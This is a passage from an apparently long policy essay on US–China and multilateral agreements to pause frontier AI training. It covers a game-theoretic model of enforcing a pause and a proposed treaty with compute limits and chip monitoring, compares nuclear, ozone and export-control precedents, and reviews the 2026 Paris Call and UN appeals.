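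| Delay between discovery and response | None | 2 months | 10.9 |
| Leader's share of control after a race | 50% | 55% | 10.8 |
| Time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats | Always 12 months | Shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Follower's compute | Far below the leader's | Equal to the leader's | Never possible |
| Follower's safety research | Half as productive as the leader's | Matches the leader's, with verification | 25.5 |

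The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that both governments learn what they find. It sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. When Gan substituted the higher risks from the simulated race, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that a cheated leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond would not deter cheating. Greater fear of AI can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce.

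The shrinking window is a more robust result than the figure of 18.9 months, which is not a forecast. The window shrinks in every variation Gan tried in which a country had any time to respond. The shrinking also follows directly from the growth of compute, so limiting that growth would slow it. Al Ramiah and colleagues include quotas on chip production among the tools for their Compute Pause Button. Quotas would leave countries more time to respond, but would also give chip makers a stronger reason to fight the agreement.

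### The politics the model leaves out

The model treats each country as a single player with no parliament, companies or voters, so there is no one to reject the agreement as the European Parliament rejected ACTA.

Gan's condition gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a legislature has to approve the pause and thinks cooperation is worth only 1.0 more than racing, not 1.5. It would accept at most 0.037 discoveries a month, so the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 10.3 months. Support would run out just before month 6 instead of month 18.9. If the government shared the legislature's view, it would also be more tempted to cheat, and the pause could never begin.

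Of the 1.5 that each country gains, 0.6 is money it saves by not developing new models. Some of that saving would be lost income for the companies that supply AI developers. As Olson would expect, those companies would notice the loss more than taxpayers would notice the saving.

Gan's model also treats monitoring only as an expense. Gan acknowledges that it omits the risk that inspectors checking a rival's data centres will learn things that help their own government in a conflict. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this risk is why arms control is rare.

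### A proposed treaty

The most complete draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so.

The two countries would run the agreement through an Executive Council that could later admit other countries. The draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 1047. The ban would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four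 times the upper limit.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and put inspectors in data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit would affect many universities and start-ups, which could object as internet users did to SOPA. An agreement that covered only the largest data centres would affect far fewer people but would leave more chips unmonitored.

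The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken a limit on chips alone. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and accept them only because they expect the alternative to be worse.

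States that stayed outside would lose access to advanced chips. Members could impose sanctions on them and, if those failed, disrupt their AI projects. The draft would have two governments write rules for everyone else, which was the complaint about ACTA. Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries are the centres of frontier AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other states to join once those states understand the danger, and would also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure.

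The halt could last decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI carefully. The plan's designers say its drawbacks include lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They concede that the political will does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

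Plan A, a separate proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, cooperation would become impossible after less than a third of that time.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. They note that other governments have adopted similar measures but caution that the same measures might not work for AI.

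The NPT let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology. They made most of the political concessions, since they gave up a weapon that others kept. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) share the cost of inspections, and rich countries pay the most.

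The IAEA's inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. At first they concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The agency then sought wider powers, but each state decides whether to accept them.

Some states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to get civilian reactors and fuel. Others, such as South Korea, joined under American pressure while relying on American protection. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, exporting countries agreed to restrict their nuclear sales. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

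In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because alliances and expense also discouraged countries from building them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that states accepted unprecedented inspections because their leaders feared nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to one. Few leaders have yet expressed comparable fear of AI.

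### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Companies and consumers in rich countries bore the first costs. Since 1991 rich countries have also paid more than $3 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals each year, and a committee usually offers help to a country that falls behind before any penalty. Scientists can also check the reports independently by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China acted against illegal producers. No comparable measurement would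 reveal a secret AI training run in a small building.

The protocol encouraged countries to join by banning trade in the chemicals with those that had not. It also gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. It did not prevent a large black market in the 1990s, and some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.

Industry's position matters most for the comparison with AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986, when it was working on substitutes to sell. A cap on compute would give Nvidia no substitute to sell. A rule requiring data centres to replace their existing chips with tamper-resistant ones might give it one, and a chip maker could find that easier to support.

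### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the closest precedent for today's chip controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to restrict sales of weapons and advanced technology to the Soviet Union and other communist states, whose consent they did not need.

CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee, had no treaty and no inspectors. Members agreed on lists of goods to control, each enforced the lists through its own laws, and any member could veto an exception. Exporters lost sales, which caused resentment in Western Europe, where trade with the Soviet bloc was larger than America's. Washington put pressure on countries that might undercut the controls. A 1951 law threatened to end American aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the bloc, and in the 1980s neutral states such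 as Sweden and Austria tightened their controls to keep access to American technology.

Companies sometimes evaded the export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987, and Congress then banned imports from both companies.

Allies also resisted when the United States went further than they had agreed to. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington lifted the sanctions within months. The dispute resembles the one over the MATCH Act, although ASML may depend more on American technology than the pipeline firms did.

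CoCom closed after the Cold War, when its members no longer agreed on an enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves each government to decide its own exports. CoCom lasted 45 years, which suggests that a coalition can survive leaks and quarrels while its members still see the same threat. CoCom has a serious gap as a model for limiting AI itself, because it never restrained its own members' weapons programmes.

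### Internet enforcement or arms control

How hopeful people are about an agreement depends largely on which precedents they choose. Advocates of a treaty cite the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, which are famous because they mostly worked. That makes them as poor a guide to the odds as the famous defeats of SOPA, PIPA and ACTA.

The best argument for the internet comparison is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a commercial product that private companies build and people use at work and at home. Published models are files that anyone can copy, like films. An agreement that also restricted research would have to control information, and one that covered clusters as small as 17 chips would have to supervise thousands of ordinary organisations. The agreement would also need approval from legislatures that a sudden protest can sway.

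Those who prefer the comparison with arms and trade control can reply that frontier AI involves different parties from online piracy. Frontier training takes large quantities of a physical product made in a few factories, and the main parties to an agreement would be two governments with intelligence agencies. They also have a reason to accept limits that pirates and their customers never had. Each party to an arms agreement gets the other's restraint in return for its own, which is how both countries gain in Gan's model, whereas film studios offered downloaders nothing for stopping.

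Arms control is the better comparison for an agreement between the United States and China on very large training runs, because each government would accept limits in return for limits on the other. Such an agreement could work even if many people disliked it, as long as both governments feared a race more than they resented the inspections. The comparison with online copyright enforcement fits better when the target is a published model, a research paper or a small cluster. Better algorithms will push an agreement towards these harder targets, so one that begins like arms control could gradually come to look like copyright enforcement.

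An agreement modeled on arms control could still fail to win domestic approval. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States had been the first to sign, and the treaty has still not entered into force. Opponents did not need a blackout or mass protest to defeat it, because a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### How such agreements end

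A government may hesitate to accept limits if it cannot see how they will be lifted. Finke surveyed earlier treaties and found that none defined when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

| Treaty | Length | How a member could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
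| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing such events | Nobody has left, but Russia's president admitted past violations |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months' notice, citing such events | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has expired |
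| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

Finke considered several conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute, assuming China and NATO members had signed. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the time preparing to race when it arrived. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to prolong the limits might cause one. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement.

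Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, chiefly if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

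This timetable looks too slow for Gan's example, in which the follower's catch-up time falls to roughly four months by about month 32 of the pause. For almost half of Finke's five-year term, a state that discovered a rival's secret advance and gave notice could be overtaken before it was free to respond. The agreement would need to let states restart sooner after a proven violation, as in Gan's model, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as proof.

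### What governments promised in November 2026

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Early accounts listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the declaration remains open to new signatories, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

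The developers make the firmest promise, committing to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. They also promise to disclose known risks. They will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company can decide how much testing to allow. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories recognise the value of better arrangements for reporting serious incidents and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

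The declaration sets no limit on compute and no deadline or penalty, although the Netherlands and Japan, which control essential chipmaking machines, both signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration has no shared limits on risk and reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that it has no means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, by the philosopher Mathias Risse, argues that the EU has serious rules but little frontier AI to apply them to. The Paris signatories have a similar weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed but the United States, the government with the most power over them, did not.

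The US government has preferred looser arrangements. In September, President Trump brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) described as mainly self-regulation.

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

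A secretary-general cannot commit member states to anything, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted. But his appeal has an audience. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. A UN framework would avoid ACTA's mistake of leaving out the states its negotiators hoped to recruit, but it would give many more governments a chance to weaken it.

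Many of those governments want more compute. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic supply, and their final statement urged investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could offer access to governments that accepted limits, much as the NPT offered civilian nuclear technology.
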